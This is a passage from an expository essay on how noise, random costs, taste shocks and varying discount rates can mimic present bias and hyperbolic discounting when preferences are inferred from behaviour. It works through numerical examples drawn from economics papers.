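While the student waits, a reward of 0.5 with a high alpha explains her behavior. With two days left, the textbook's optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do the work at the last minute, but she does it. At an alpha of 10, a student with a reward of 0.5 would wait eight days and then work only about twice in a million times, because the work would leave her 1.3 worse off. A student with a reward of 3 or more would do so about six times in a million, because she should have worked much sooner. Higher alphas make this behavior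 even less likely.

Only the noisy explanations are left. At an alpha of 0.1, the student is close to tossing a coin each day, and the record has a probability of about one in 500 whatever the reward is. At an alpha of 1, the probability is between one in 500 and one in 1,000. Since all the rewards now explain the record about equally well, the posterior returns almost to the prior. The eight candidate rewards average 4.4, and by this arithmetic the estimate ends at about 4.7.

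The textbook describes the same result as the optimal model inferring an extremely noisy student whose reward is well above the cost of the work. The high estimate comes mostly from the prior rather than from evidence that she cares, because seven of the eight candidate rewards were already well above the cost. A prior with more low rewards would have made the estimate low again. The last day's work removes a wrong conclusion about R but gives almost no evidence of its true value.

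The last day is informative for the second model because, without noise, only four combinations of the textbook's candidate values would have the student wait eight days and then work: R = 4 with k = 2, and R = 6, 7 or 8 with k = 4. This is why the model's estimate of R rises well above its starting point, while its estimate of alpha barely moves.

With two days left, the model gave the last-minute work a probability of about 0.2, partly because she might really be an optimal student who doesn't care and partly because she might discount so steeply that she wouldn't work even at the deadline. The textbook argues that this is the better prediction by appealing to intuition, since most people wouldn't confidently rule out a last-minute finish. Neither the textbook nor the essay checks the 0.2 against how often such students finish.

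### Nine good predictions and a bad one

In the ten-day example, the student's behavior over the first nine days has a probability of 0.90 if she hardly cares and 0.50 if she is naive. An observer who stopped watching on the ninth evening and chose the hypothesis that had predicted best would therefore conclude that she hardly cares, even if she is naive. The predictions of the two hypotheses differ sharply only on day 10.

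In a starker version from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A program that models the goal correctly could be right every time, but a few small errors in its model of how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. Programmers who choose between the two by counting correct predictions may well choose the one that is wrong about the person's values.

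Counting correct predictions is a crude way to score a model. A score that uses the probabilities, as Bayes' rule does, heavily penalizes a confident mistake, which is why one day of work was enough to reverse the conclusion in the ten-day example. But such a score doesn't help if the last day is missing from the data, as it often will be. Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies have short records of many people but few long records of anyone. Long records also have gaps. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she sits or the job she gets afterwards.

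Looking at behavior in finer detail might favor the right explanation. Someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone reading for fun, so a model that included the goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn that similar hopes have failed before. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected language models built on such trees to predict the next word better than models that used only the preceding words. The simpler models predicted better, apparently because the tree structure mattered only in rare cases.

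They suggest identifying the predictions that depend most on the reward and concentrating on getting those right. An observer could do better with the student by setting up such a case. If the paper were due tonight, a student with R = 4 would write it, whether she is naive or consistent, and one with R = 0.8 would decline about 98% of the time. If she writes it, the observer learns that she cares and could give her ten days for the next one. A consistent student would then have more than a 99% chance of finishing before the last day, while a naive student would have a 50% chance of still having the work to do on that day.

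The wrong explanations also lead tutors to different mistakes. A tutor who thinks she doesn't care might let her drop the paper, and she would lose the 2.91 she would have gained by finishing on day 10. A tutor who puts the delay down to noise would expect her to finish the next paper early, since a student who tossed a coin every morning would have only a 1 in 512 chance of waiting nine days again. Only the tutor who sees that she is naive has a reason to set an earlier deadline. In this example an earlier deadline would gain her at most 0.09, because she loses so little by waiting.

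### Other reasons to leave it late

Steinhardt and Evans chose the problem to show a failure, and several of its features make the failure easy to see. The student has one indivisible task, every day is the same, and the observer knows the deadline and the disutility of working and of waiting. The published model also includes the right bias and no other, and the only discounters it considers are naive ones.

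In the puzzle, the student gets her reward the day after she works, but many real rewards arrive on a fixed date, such as a mark at the end of term. Suppose she gets the reward on day 11 whenever she finishes, and discounts by a steady 5% a day. Seen from day 1, working that day costs 1, while working on day 10 costs 0.63. The reward arrives on the same day either way and is only 0.09 smaller if she waits. So on day 1 she plans to work on day 10, and she does. She is consistent and makes no mistakes, but an observer who considered only noise and hyperbolic discounting as explanations would attribute to her a bias she doesn't have.

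Chebolu and Dayan (2024) conclude in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* that procrastination can come from optimal decisions as well as poor ones.

A student may also forget about the paper until a friend mentions it on the last day. If the observer considers only the three hypotheses in the ten-day example, her record will favour the naive hypothesis over indifference by 180 to 1, and the observer will confidently conclude that she has a k of 2. The ratio is large only because the other two explanations fit her record badly, and it would be the same whether or not the naive hypothesis were true.

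A student who is busy until Thursday afternoon has a good reason to wait until then. Economists who study deadlines allow for this by letting how burdensome the work is vary at random from day to day.

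## Completion dates before a deadline: when random costs and present bias fit the same data

The student with the paper faced the same choice every morning, so waiting for a better day couldn't explain the nine-day delay. When some days are better than others, even someone without present bias might wait for a good one. If we see only completion dates, a late finish could therefore reflect present bias or a run of bad days. Economists have often attributed late finishes to present bias. Brown and Previtero, for instance, class people who choose their health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that completion dates alone can't show that people are present-biased.

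### Waiting for a better day

Clara has a museum ticket that is valid for two days. A visit is worth −1 to her on a busy day, 0.2 on an ordinary day and 2 on a free, sunny day. Half of all days are busy, a quarter are ordinary and a quarter are sunny, whatever the day before was like. Each morning she sees what kind of day it is and decides whether to go. If she never uses the ticket, she loses nothing.

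Problems of this kind are called optimal stopping, and the way to solve them is to start from the last day. On day two Clara goes if the visit is worth more than 0, which is true half the time. Seen from day one, keeping the ticket is therefore worth, on average,

1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.55

On day one, Clara should go only if the visit is worth more than 0.55, which means only if it is sunny. Among many people like her, a quarter go on day one and half of the rest go on day two.

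Heidhues and Strack add time inconsistency through quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler relative of the hyperbolic curve. The person multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias, and also applies an ordinary discount factor for each day of delay. Even without ordinary discounting, a present-bias factor of 0.8 makes people who planned to wait for $110 take $100 the day before, because it reduces tomorrow's $110 to $88 and leaves today's $100 unchanged.

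In their model, a person gets the whole net benefit on the day they do the task and nothing on other days, except that any penalty for missing the deadline comes the day after it. The ticket fits this pattern, with a penalty of zero. Suppose present bias is Clara's only form of discounting. Then on day one she goes if today's visit is worth more than her present-bias factor times 0.55. Her bias doesn't affect her choice on day two, because there are no later payoffs to consider. She therefore forecasts that choice correctly and uses the same day-one cutoff whether she is naive or sophisticated.

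| Present-bias factor | Worth of an ordinary day | Cutoff on day one | Share who go on day one | Share of the rest who go on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.275 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.165 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Factors of 1 and 0.5 give the same completion rates even if the observer knows exactly what each kind of day is worth. A ticket valid for more days wouldn't separate them, since in both cases Clara would go only on sunny days until the last day. With a factor of 0.3 she would also go on an ordinary first day, and the observer would notice. But if the observer thinks an ordinary day may be worth 0.1 instead of 0.2, a factor of 0.3 fits the original rates too.

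Present bias makes Clara go too early because the pleasure is immediate. When the task is a nuisance and the penalty for skipping it comes later, the same bias makes people put it off. Heidhues and Strack's example is a parking fine due within thirty days, with a penalty of 5 for missing the deadline. They compare a time-consistent driver with a sophisticated one whose present-bias factor is 0.8 and whose daily hassle of paying has a somewhat different distribution. The two drivers' chances of paying differ by at most 0.5% on any day, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they still haven't paid.

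### Why the rate rises

Heidhues and Strack first show that a person's chance of finishing on a given day, if they haven't finished already, never falls as the deadline approaches. This holds for any present-bias factor, any ordinary discount factor and any degree of naivety, as long as each day's net benefit is drawn independently from the same distribution and missing the deadline brings no reward.

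When a time-consistent person has many days left, it makes sense to be picky, because a very good day for doing the task will probably come along. As the deadline nears, that becomes less likely, so it makes sense to settle for a less good day.

An extra day before the deadline never hurts someone who is present-biased and knows it, even though they might seem to have a reason to act early, before a later self chooses badly. When the task is unpleasant, any cost that a later self bears looks smaller from today. When the task is pleasant, a later self may act too soon, but whenever that impatient self chooses to wait, the more patient earlier self also prefers waiting.

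So a person in this model never wants an earlier deadline, even if they are biased and know it. Yet some students set themselves early deadlines, and researchers have used this to identify people who know that they procrastinate. In a 2019 working version of *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack conclude that such students either don't discount quasi-hyperbolically or expect later days to differ from earlier ones.

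A falling completion rate would refute the model for a single person, but not for a group. Suppose half of a group always finishes on the first of three days and the other half always on the last. The daily completion rates among people who haven't yet finished are 50%, 0% and 100%, although neither half's own rate ever falls.

### Fitting any rising pattern with any bias

Conversely, a person with any present-bias factor can produce any completion rates that never fall and lie strictly between 0 and 1, given the right distribution of daily benefits. Heidhues and Strack prove this for sophisticated people with any penalty, and for fully naive people when there is some penalty and some ordinary discounting.

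In the two-day case a single inequality does the work. Completion rates of 1/4 and then 1/2 fix the probabilities: a quarter of days must be good enough for day one, and another quarter good enough only for day two. They don't fix what those days are worth. If a sunny day is worth 2 and an ordinary day is worth m, Clara skips an ordinary first day as long as

m ≤ factor × (m + 2) / 4, which simplifies to m ≤ 2 × factor / (4 − factor)

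The limit is 0.67 for a factor of 1, 0.29 for a factor of 0.5 and 0.16 for a factor of 0.3. However strong the bias is, some positive m is small enough.

With more days, changing the value of one kind of day shifts the cutoffs on all earlier days, so the observer has to fit all the values together. For sophisticated people, Heidhues and Strack place the possible benefits exactly at the cutoffs. They then solve for the cutoffs with a chain of linear equations, working backward from the deadline.

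The proof for naive people is different. It starts with a guess at the cutoffs and a distribution that would give the right completion rates if the guess were correct. The cutoffs that this distribution actually produces become the next guess. A higher guess always produces a better distribution, which always produces higher cutoffs. Tarski's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that at least one guess reproduces itself, and that guess gives the required distribution. Neither proof works for people who are only partly naive, so the theorems don't cover them.

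Assuming the same cost distribution every day helps the observer, because a distribution that could vary by day would fit any record of completion dates, whatever people's time preferences. For example, suppose the task costs either 0 or 1 each day, and people do it only when it costs 0. Setting each day's chance of a zero cost equal to that day's completion rate then reproduces the record.

Knowing the mean and variance of the benefits doesn't help either, unless the observer also knows the penalty. A patient, time-consistent person makes the same decisions if we add the same amount to every benefit and to the penalty, or multiply them all by the same positive number. The observer can therefore choose any mean and variance for the benefits and still explain the completion dates without present bias.

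The two explanations imply different advice. Suppose half of the ticket-holders go on day one and half of the rest on day two. This could happen if an ordinary day is worth 0.2 to them and their present-bias factor is 0.3. Those who go on an ordinary first day then get 0.2, when waiting would have given them 0.55 on average. It could also happen if an ordinary day is worth 1 and they have no bias. Waiting is then worth 0.75, so they are right to go. Persuading them to wait would leave them 0.35 better off on average in the first case and 0.25 worse off in the second.

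### What the assumed shape contributes

In practice, economists estimate present bias by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of benefits. A common choice is the logistic distribution, which describes the difference between the softmax rule's Gumbel shocks when there are only two options. Each present-bias factor then predicts a slightly different rise in the completion rate, and the observer can choose the factor that fits best.

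Heidhues and Strack show how much of the answer comes from the shape. Their imaginary person is perfectly time-consistent and has five days to do a task. The daily benefit is uniform, meaning that every value within a certain range is equally likely. The analyst knows the exact completion rates, the mean and variance of the benefit, and that there is no ordinary discounting, but assumes the wrong shape. The table gives the present-bias factor that fits best if the analyst takes the person to be naive, and the completion rates it implies. (On day four every row has a rate of 50%, and on day five the person has to finish.)

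| Assumed shape | Best-fitting factor | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the truth) | 1 | 25.8% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Normal | 0.82 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 37.2% |
| Logistic (softmax) | 0.76 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 37.2% |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 0.63 | 26.2% | 30.1% | 36.5% |

An analyst who uses softmax would report a substantial bias in someone who has none, and would see no sign of the error in the fit. Even with data from roughly 100,000 people, the record would be only about three times as probable under the uniform shape, which is the true one, as under the normal shape. A fifth shape, the lopsided extreme-value distribution, gives a present-bias factor of 0.56 and a visibly worse fit. An analyst who tried all four wrong shapes and kept the best would choose the normal one and conclude that the person was naive, with a factor of 0.82.

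Assuming the wrong distribution can also make a time-consistent person look biased towards the future. In their *Online Appendix for Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021), Heidhues and Strack simulate such a person with a logistic distribution. The estimated present-bias factor is 0.96 if the distribution is assumed to be Laplace and 1.19 if it is assumed to be extreme-value. They also simulate a naive person with a true factor of 0.9 and uniform benefits, for whom the softmax estimate over five days is 0.67. As the deadline is lengthened to as many as 60 days, the estimates eventually move further from 0.9 for all four of the wrong distributions they tried.

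*Procrastination in the Field* (Martinez, Meier and Sprenger, 2023) studies when about 22,000 people filed their tax returns. A model with present bias matched the sharp rise in filing before the deadline better than one with ordinary discounting. By Heidhues and Strack's theorem, a model without present bias would also have matched that rise, given some distribution of the daily hassle of filing.

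But *Procrastination in the Field* also tests the present-bias model on the Stimulus Act of 2008, which changed what people stood to gain by filing. The model predicted their response better than one without present bias. An experiment linked people's measured present bias to when they filed. These results are better evidence than the filing dates themselves, because a distribution chosen to fit one year's dates would not necessarily predict how people respond to a new incentive. The test still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as on present bias.

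### Asking what waiting is worth

An observer can narrow the range of possible present-bias factors, without assuming a shape for the cost distribution, by measuring how much people value the remaining time. For taxes, that might mean asking how much they would pay to have someone else file the return immediately, with no hassle. Heidhues and Strack work out exactly which factors remain possible for sophisticated people who value small sums of money in proportion to their size.

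Suppose Clara is sophisticated and has no bias, her ticket lasts three days, and each evening the observer learns the lowest price at which she would sell it. The price is 0.9125 on the first evening and 0.55 on the second. The rates at which people like her use the ticket are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The second evening's price must equal her factor times the average benefit on day three. The first evening's price must equal

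factor × (sunny day's worth) / 4 + 3/4 × 0.55

The last term covers the days on which she would wait again, and it needs no further factor because the 0.55 already includes one. These two equations imply that a sunny day is worth 2/factor and an ordinary day 0.2/factor. A factor of 0.3 would make an ordinary day worth 0.67, so Clara would have gone on an ordinary second day, when waiting was worth only 0.55. The completion rates show that she didn't, so the factor must be at least 0.36. With a two-day ticket, the selling price would not have ruled out any factors.

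More days help distinguish present bias from random costs, because the value of waiting for a lucky draw drops quickly as the draws run out, while a biased person's reluctance to act stays much the same. In the case with uniform benefits and no bias, prices over five days are consistent with any present-bias factor between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst knows that there is no ordinary discounting. Prices over twenty days leave only a narrow range. But if the analyst doesn't know the ordinary discount factor, a present-bias factor of 0.84 is still possible after twenty days.

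Observing payments around several deadlines may still not distinguish present bias from a different distribution of random costs. New York City adds a new penalty each time a driver misses one of several deadlines for paying a parking ticket, so the payment rate rises towards each deadline and drops after it. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulate three deadlines twenty days apart, each with a penalty of 20. The daily effort cost is zero 1% of the time and otherwise falls between zero and about 1,500. A present-bias factor of 0.8 lowers the payment rate throughout. Lowering the maximum effort cost to about 1,100 raises it again, producing a curve almost indistinguishable from that of unbiased drivers with the original costs.

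Drivers also forget. If they forget quickly, the payment rate falls in the long stretches between deadlines. Neither present bias nor varying effort costs would produce this fall in a single driver, but a mixture of prompt and slow payers would produce it in the group. Heffetz and colleagues therefore doubt that payment dates alone can show that drivers forget, either.

Changes that act through only one cause can help tell the explanations apart. For example, a reminder letter should affect only people who have forgotten. To detect present bias, an observer would need the effort a task takes and its price in money to vary separately. A present-biased person gives effort today more weight than money they will miss later, so they should respond more strongly to a change in effort. But the burden of effort is hard to observe.

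### Variables that change only the future

Heidhues and Strack keep the distribution of benefits the same every day and leave its shape open. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead assume Gumbel shocks, and therefore softmax choices, but let the utility of each option vary freely with the circumstances and the date. The people in their model choose repeatedly and are sophisticated. Here too, knowing the shape of the noise isn't enough to identify the discount factors, because for every combination of a present-bias factor and an ordinary discount factor, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the observed choices.

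What can break the tie is a variable that changes a person's future but not the payoff from today's choice. Take someone who buys margarine every week and tends to stick with the brand they bought last. The price of brand B doesn't affect how much they enjoy brand A today. Under the softmax rule, a shopper who ignored the future would therefore keep the same odds of buying A over butter, whatever B cost. But B's price this week helps to predict its price next week, and buying A now would make the shopper less inclined to switch to B then. If the odds of A over butter move with B's price, the shopper is thinking ahead, and the size of the movement shows how much weight the future gets. (This works only for shoppers who last bought a brand other than A, because buying A again wouldn't change their loyalty.)

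Two variables of this kind usually reduce the possibilities to a finite number of pairs of factors. In Abbring and colleagues' three-period example, they leave only one pair. The table shows why two periods are not enough.

| Weight on a later payoff | Present-bias factor 0.8, discount factor 0.5 | Present-bias factor 0.5, discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2, seen from period 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
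| Period 3, seen from period 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Period 3, seen from period 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

A payoff one period ahead is weighted by the product of the present-bias factor and the discount factor, so that weight alone can't identify either one. Pairs of factors with the same product differ only in the weight they give a payoff two periods ahead, which has a small and indirect influence on what people do in period 1.

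Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods, with a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.5. Their method recovered both factors from the exact choice probabilities. They then drew 100 datasets with sampling error. The estimated product of the two factors, which is the weight people give the next period, stayed close to 0.4, but the separate estimates were spread along the curve of pairs whose product is about 0.4. Even a million people were too few to show how much of the discounting was present bias.

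When they fitted a model without present bias to the same simulated people, they estimated a discount factor of 0.40, which is the product of the present-bias and discount factors used in the simulation. They also report an earlier result from Daljord, Dubé and Kong, who assumed steady discounting and estimated from margarine purchases that shoppers discount by a factor of 0.41 a week. At that rate a payoff four weeks away would count for 3% of its value, which is hard to believe of anyone who saves money. A strong present bias with mild discounting afterwards could have produced the same estimate.

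Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the kind of evidence they use, which only indirectly captures the defining feature of present bias, that people change their minds as a reward comes close. A record of purchases or completion dates shows only what someone did when the day came. To see the change of mind, an observer also needs to know what the person would have chosen in advance.

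## Changed plans: how noise can look like time inconsistency

Suppose an observer does know what people chose in advance. On Monday, 100 office workers order lunch for Friday, with 80 ordering salad and 20 ordering cake. On Friday the kitchen lets them change their orders, and by then each person has a 20% chance of wanting the other dish. So on average, 16 people switch from salad to cake and 4 switch from cake to salad.

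Nobody in this example is time-inconsistent, even though four times as many people switched from salad to cake as from cake to salad. Everyone had the same chance of a taste shock, and a fifth of each group switched. The counts differ, and so look like evidence of temptation, because more people had planned to eat salad.

Random errors produce a different pattern. Suppose all 100 people prefer salad on both days, and the softmax rule gives each of them an 80% chance of choosing it. Monday's orders are again 80 to 20. On Friday, 16 of the 80 switch to cake and 16 of the 20 switch to salad. If preferences are fixed and each person errs as often on Friday as on Monday, the numbers switching in each direction are equal on average, even if some people err more than others. If people are more careless on Friday, which the model represents as a lower alpha, the share choosing salad falls towards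 a half, and this can look like a craving for cake.

### What a consistent person can do

In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported a larger shift. About 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they got a surprise chance to change their minds a week later. Taste shocks equally likely to push people either way would have left the split at 50–50. Economists often cite the shift as a classic case of time inconsistency.

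Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, reproduce these figures with imaginary people who have no bias. Each has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day, and then the healthy snack is better for them by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel compares the averages, and the healthy snack wins:

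0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

Suppose that 38% of people don't know how they will feel, and the other 62% do. All of the first group plan to have the healthy snack, and so do a fifth of the second, which makes 50% in total. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged want it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The paper gives the figure as 38%, but that includes people who turn out to feel gorged and keep the healthy snack.)

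This works because a plan takes into account how much better each option might be, while a choice on the day shows only which one is better. If a person who plans to eat salad has a chance q of wanting cake on the day, her plan makes sense as long as

salad's advantage on salad days > q / (1 − q) × cake's advantage on cake days

If 30 of the 50 people who planned a healthy snack abandoned it, q is 60% and the healthy snack's advantage has to be only 1.5 times as large. If 99% abandoned it, the advantage would have to be 99 times as large. The choices alone don't rule that out, though an observer may reasonably find it absurd for a snack.

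Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this. They assume that an observer knows a person's complete ranking of the options in advance and the exact probability of every ranking she might have on the day. They also assume that the options lie along a line and that she likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Under these assumptions, the data contradict time consistency only if she prefers one option to another in advance but always prefers the second to the first on the day. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of changed plans whose data show this pattern.

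When the options don't lie along a line, as with a menu of several foods, subtler patterns of choice can also contradict time consistency. But no pattern can if every option has some chance of being the person's favourite on the day, and softmax choice, read as the result of taste shocks, always gives every option such a chance. An economist who fits a softmax model to lunch orders can therefore estimate a strong present bias from data that a time-consistent person could have produced.

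### One record, many estimates

The size of the bias is just as hard to determine. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person must divide a fixed amount of work between two sessions. She plans in advance to do half in each. When the first session arrives, she does 45% of the total work in it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The observer also knows exactly how the unpleasantness of a session grows with the amount of work, for instance as the square or cube of that amount.

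The estimated present-bias factor depends on what she learned between making the plan and starting work. The table shows some possibilities, all of which fit the data perfectly.

| What she learns about how tiring the work will be | Factor if unpleasantness grows with the square | Factor if it grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Both sessions | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Second session only | 0.93 | 1.11 |
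| First session only | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| First session, and a bad one makes the second even worse | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| First session, and a bad one makes the second only somewhat worse | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Economists usually make the assumption in the first row. The second and third rows differ because the shocks are lopsided, with a few exhausting sessions and most slightly easier than average. She plans for the average. If she learns about the second session, it usually turns out to be easier than she planned for, which is a good reason to leave more work for it, so present bias explains little of the delay. If she learns about the first session, it is usually easier than average, and a consistent person would then do more than she planned. She does less, so the estimated bias must be stronger.

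Strack and Taubinsky also examine real data from an experiment of this kind, which Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger published in 2015. Even after they drop the most extreme 20% of individual estimates, any present-bias factor from 0.66 to 1.12 could have produced the results.

### Putting a price on the switch

To measure the bias, an observer has to find out which option a person prefers and how strongly. Strack and Taubinsky suggest repeating the snack experiment with prices. The experimenter would ask each person, in advance and again on the day, how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. The money would be due at a later date in both cases, so that it is never an immediate temptation.

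Suppose a woman would pay $1 in advance to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, 20% of the time she would pay $5 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one, and 80% of the time she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy one instead. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy one. A time-consistent person with the same preferences on the day would have offered only $0.20 in advance, so the extra $0.80 shows that she is time-inconsistent. An observer who saw only which snacks the two people chose couldn't tell them apart.

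Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the same idea to study work. They asked people how much work they would do for various wages, both in advance and when the work was about to start, and paid the wages later. If someone wants $10 for a task when she agrees to it in advance and $12.50 on average when she must start right away, her present-bias factor is 10/12.5, or 0.8.

This method requires that tiredness or hunger doesn't change what later money is worth to the person. That is plausible for a few dollars, but less so for large sums paid to people whose incomes go up and down. Work due in a year could be used instead of money, since a person will learn little in one week about how tiring it will be. The method also requires people to forecast their own moods correctly. Someone who underestimates how often she will crave the unhealthy snack would show the same gap in prices without any bias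 towards the present.

### Money and bad weeks

Many experiments on time preference ask people to choose between sums of money paid on different dates, rather than between goods or amounts of effort. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that such choices depend on a household's finances as well as its patience.

Suppose two households each earn 3 coins a week and can borrow or save without interest. One cares about both weeks equally and spends 3 in each. The other gives next week half the weight of this week and spends 4 now and 2 later. If the value of spending is its logarithm, an extra coin is worth 1/3 to the first household in either week. It is worth 1/4 to the second household this week, and 1/2 next week, which the half weight reduces to 1/4. Each household has already arranged its spending so that a coin now and a coin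 later are worth the same to it, so both give the same answers in the experiment.

Poor households often can't borrow easily. When a roof leaks, the household needs cash at once and takes the smaller, earlier payment, although a week before it would have planned to wait for the larger one. It reverses its choice even though it is as patient as before.

Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali. In three consecutive weeks, they offered the head of each household a series of choices between various sums today and 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) in a week, and the same choices with both dates a week later. They measured impatience by the ratio of the later sum to the earlier sum at which the person switched. The ratio averaged about 4.7, and it was about 0.27 higher in weeks when a household had suffered a theft, an illness or damage to its property. An extra $100 of income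 from sources the household couldn't control lowered it by about 0.41. These effects are modest, especially since $100 is about three times the median weekly income, but there would be no effect if people considered the experiment in isolation from their finances.

Between 70% and 76% of households made the same choices for both pairs of dates. In the first week, 15.0% were more patient about the later pair, as present bias predicts, and 15.1% were more patient about the earlier pair. Counting only the first group would have made those households look present-biased.

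Average choices are more informative in Dean and Sautmann's model. If the economy is stable and borrowing is costly but possible, a population that is more patient on average about the later pair must be present-biased. But a present-biased population need not show this pattern, so the even split in Mali doesn't show that these households are time-consistent.

### Hyperbolas made of steady discounters

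Noise can also create a hyperbolic curve without anyone changing a plan. Suppose each person in a group discounts at a steady rate r, so that a payment at delay t has a weight of e^(−rt). The rates differ between people and follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which means that low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. To get the group's average weight, we multiply each person's weight by how common that rate is, (1/k) × e^(−r/k), and add up over all rates:

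average weight = ∫ (1/k) × e^(−r/k) × e^(−rt) dr = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. With a mean rate of 20% a month, the average weight is 0.50 after 5 months and 0.20 after 20 months. A person with a steady rate of 20% would have weights of 0.37 and 0.02. At long delays, the impatient people value the payment at almost nothing, so the average comes almost entirely from the patient ones.

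The group can even seem to change its mind. On average, its members value $100 now more than $110 in a month ($100 against $91.67), but when both payments are a year further away, they value the $110 more ($30.56 against $29.41). The reversal disappears if the observer has people choose between the two payments and counts how many choose each. A steady discounter takes the $110 whenever r is below 9.5%, however far away both payments are, so 38% of the group choose it in both cases.

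The same formula applies to one person whose rate varies from day to day. The prices she would pay, averaged over many days, follow a hyperbola, but the share of days on which she chooses the $110 doesn't depend on how far away the payments are. Softmax noise around a fixed discount rate can't reverse her usual choice either. It brings her choices between distant payments closer to an even split, but she still picks the better one more than half the time. He and Bhatia (2018) showed in *Noisy Time Preference* that her usual choice can switch only when both kinds of noise are present.

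Their example is a choice between $5 now and $10 in a month. Suppose the person's monthly discount factor varies evenly between 0.23 and 0.73, with an average of 0.48, and alpha is 1. She chooses the $5 about 53% of the time, but only 48% of the time if both payments are a month further away. On her most impatient days, her probability of taking the immediate $5 is 94%. When both payments are distant, she hardly values either on such a day, so her choice is closer to random and the probability falls to 65%. On her most patient days, both distant payments still matter to her, and her probability of taking the $10 falls only from 91% to 84%. So her patient days have more influence over the distant choice.

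### How well a varying rate fits

He, Golman and Bhatia (2019), in *Variable time preference*, tested this explanation on 81 students in two experiments. Each student chose between a hypothetical $100, available at once or after up to 9 months, and a different sum 3, 6 or 9 months after that. Every student answered the same 60 questions four times. The researchers then compared seven models, each with softmax noise. The table shows five of them. The fit is the logarithm of the probability of the data, with a built-in penalty for flexible models, and a number closer to zero is better.

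| Model | Fit, experiment 1 | Fit, experiment 2 | Students it fits best (experiments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate | −3,070 | −3,401 | 10%, 26% |
| Steady discounting, with a rate that varies between questions | −3,011 | −3,391 | 21%, 24% |
| Simple hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt) | −3,274 | −3,746 | 10%, 14% |
| Hyperbola with an extra parameter | −3,052 | −3,428 | 38%, 19% |
| Present-bias factor | −3,112 | −3,460 | 0%, 2% |

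The varying rate has the best total fit in both experiments, but the more flexible hyperbola is the best model for slightly more students (28% against 22% across both experiments). The experiments also weren't a demanding test of how well the models explain hyperbolic behaviour, because the students showed little of it. In the first experiment, they chose the later payment 65.9% of the time when the $100 was immediate and 67.8% when it was nine months away. In the second, the figures were 47.6% and 49.1%.

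The varying-rate model better explains the students' mistakes. In some questions, the later payment was also smaller, so no discounter should choose it. The students chose it 3.8% of the time in the first experiment. The varying-rate model predicts 6.1%, and the five models with softmax noise alone predict between 8.7% and 11.6%. A person whose patience varies will go back and forth on close trade-offs but will never prefer a smaller, later payment, so the model can explain her changing choices with fewer outright errors.

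Still, this kind of noise can explain only a little apparent present bias. He and colleagues searched a wide range of questions and settings. Their model switched from the earlier payment to the later one, as hyperbolic discounters do, in 0.73% of cases, and it never switched in the opposite direction.

### Options that are hard to compare

People may also choose noisily because the options are hard to compare. $60 in 61 days is obviously better than $40 in 60 days, but $100 in three years is harder to compare with $40 in 60 days. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024, updated October 2026), the ease of a comparison depends on how much more one option is worth than the other, divided by how differently the two spread their payments over time. This ratio is highest when, at every moment, one option has paid out at least as much in total as the other.

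Shubatt and Yang tested their model, which combines steady discounting with a measure of how hard the options are to compare, on 1,097 choices between payments at different dates. Each person made 50 choices, and 10 of the questions appeared twice. People contradicted themselves about 5% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about four times as often on the hardest. The model explained 89% of the variation in choices between problems, compared with 79% for hyperbolic discounting with softmax noise.

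Difficulty makes direct choices noisier but, in this model, doesn't bias them toward either option. It does bias the prices people put on delayed payments. Suppose an experimenter asks how much today is as good as $30 in a week, and offers a list of answers from $0 to $30. Someone who is unsure tends to pick an answer too close to the middle of the list. If her true answer is $29, she might say $25 and seem very impatient. If the payment is three years away and her true answer is $8, she might say $11 and seem more patient than she is. Together, these errors look like hyperbolic discounting.

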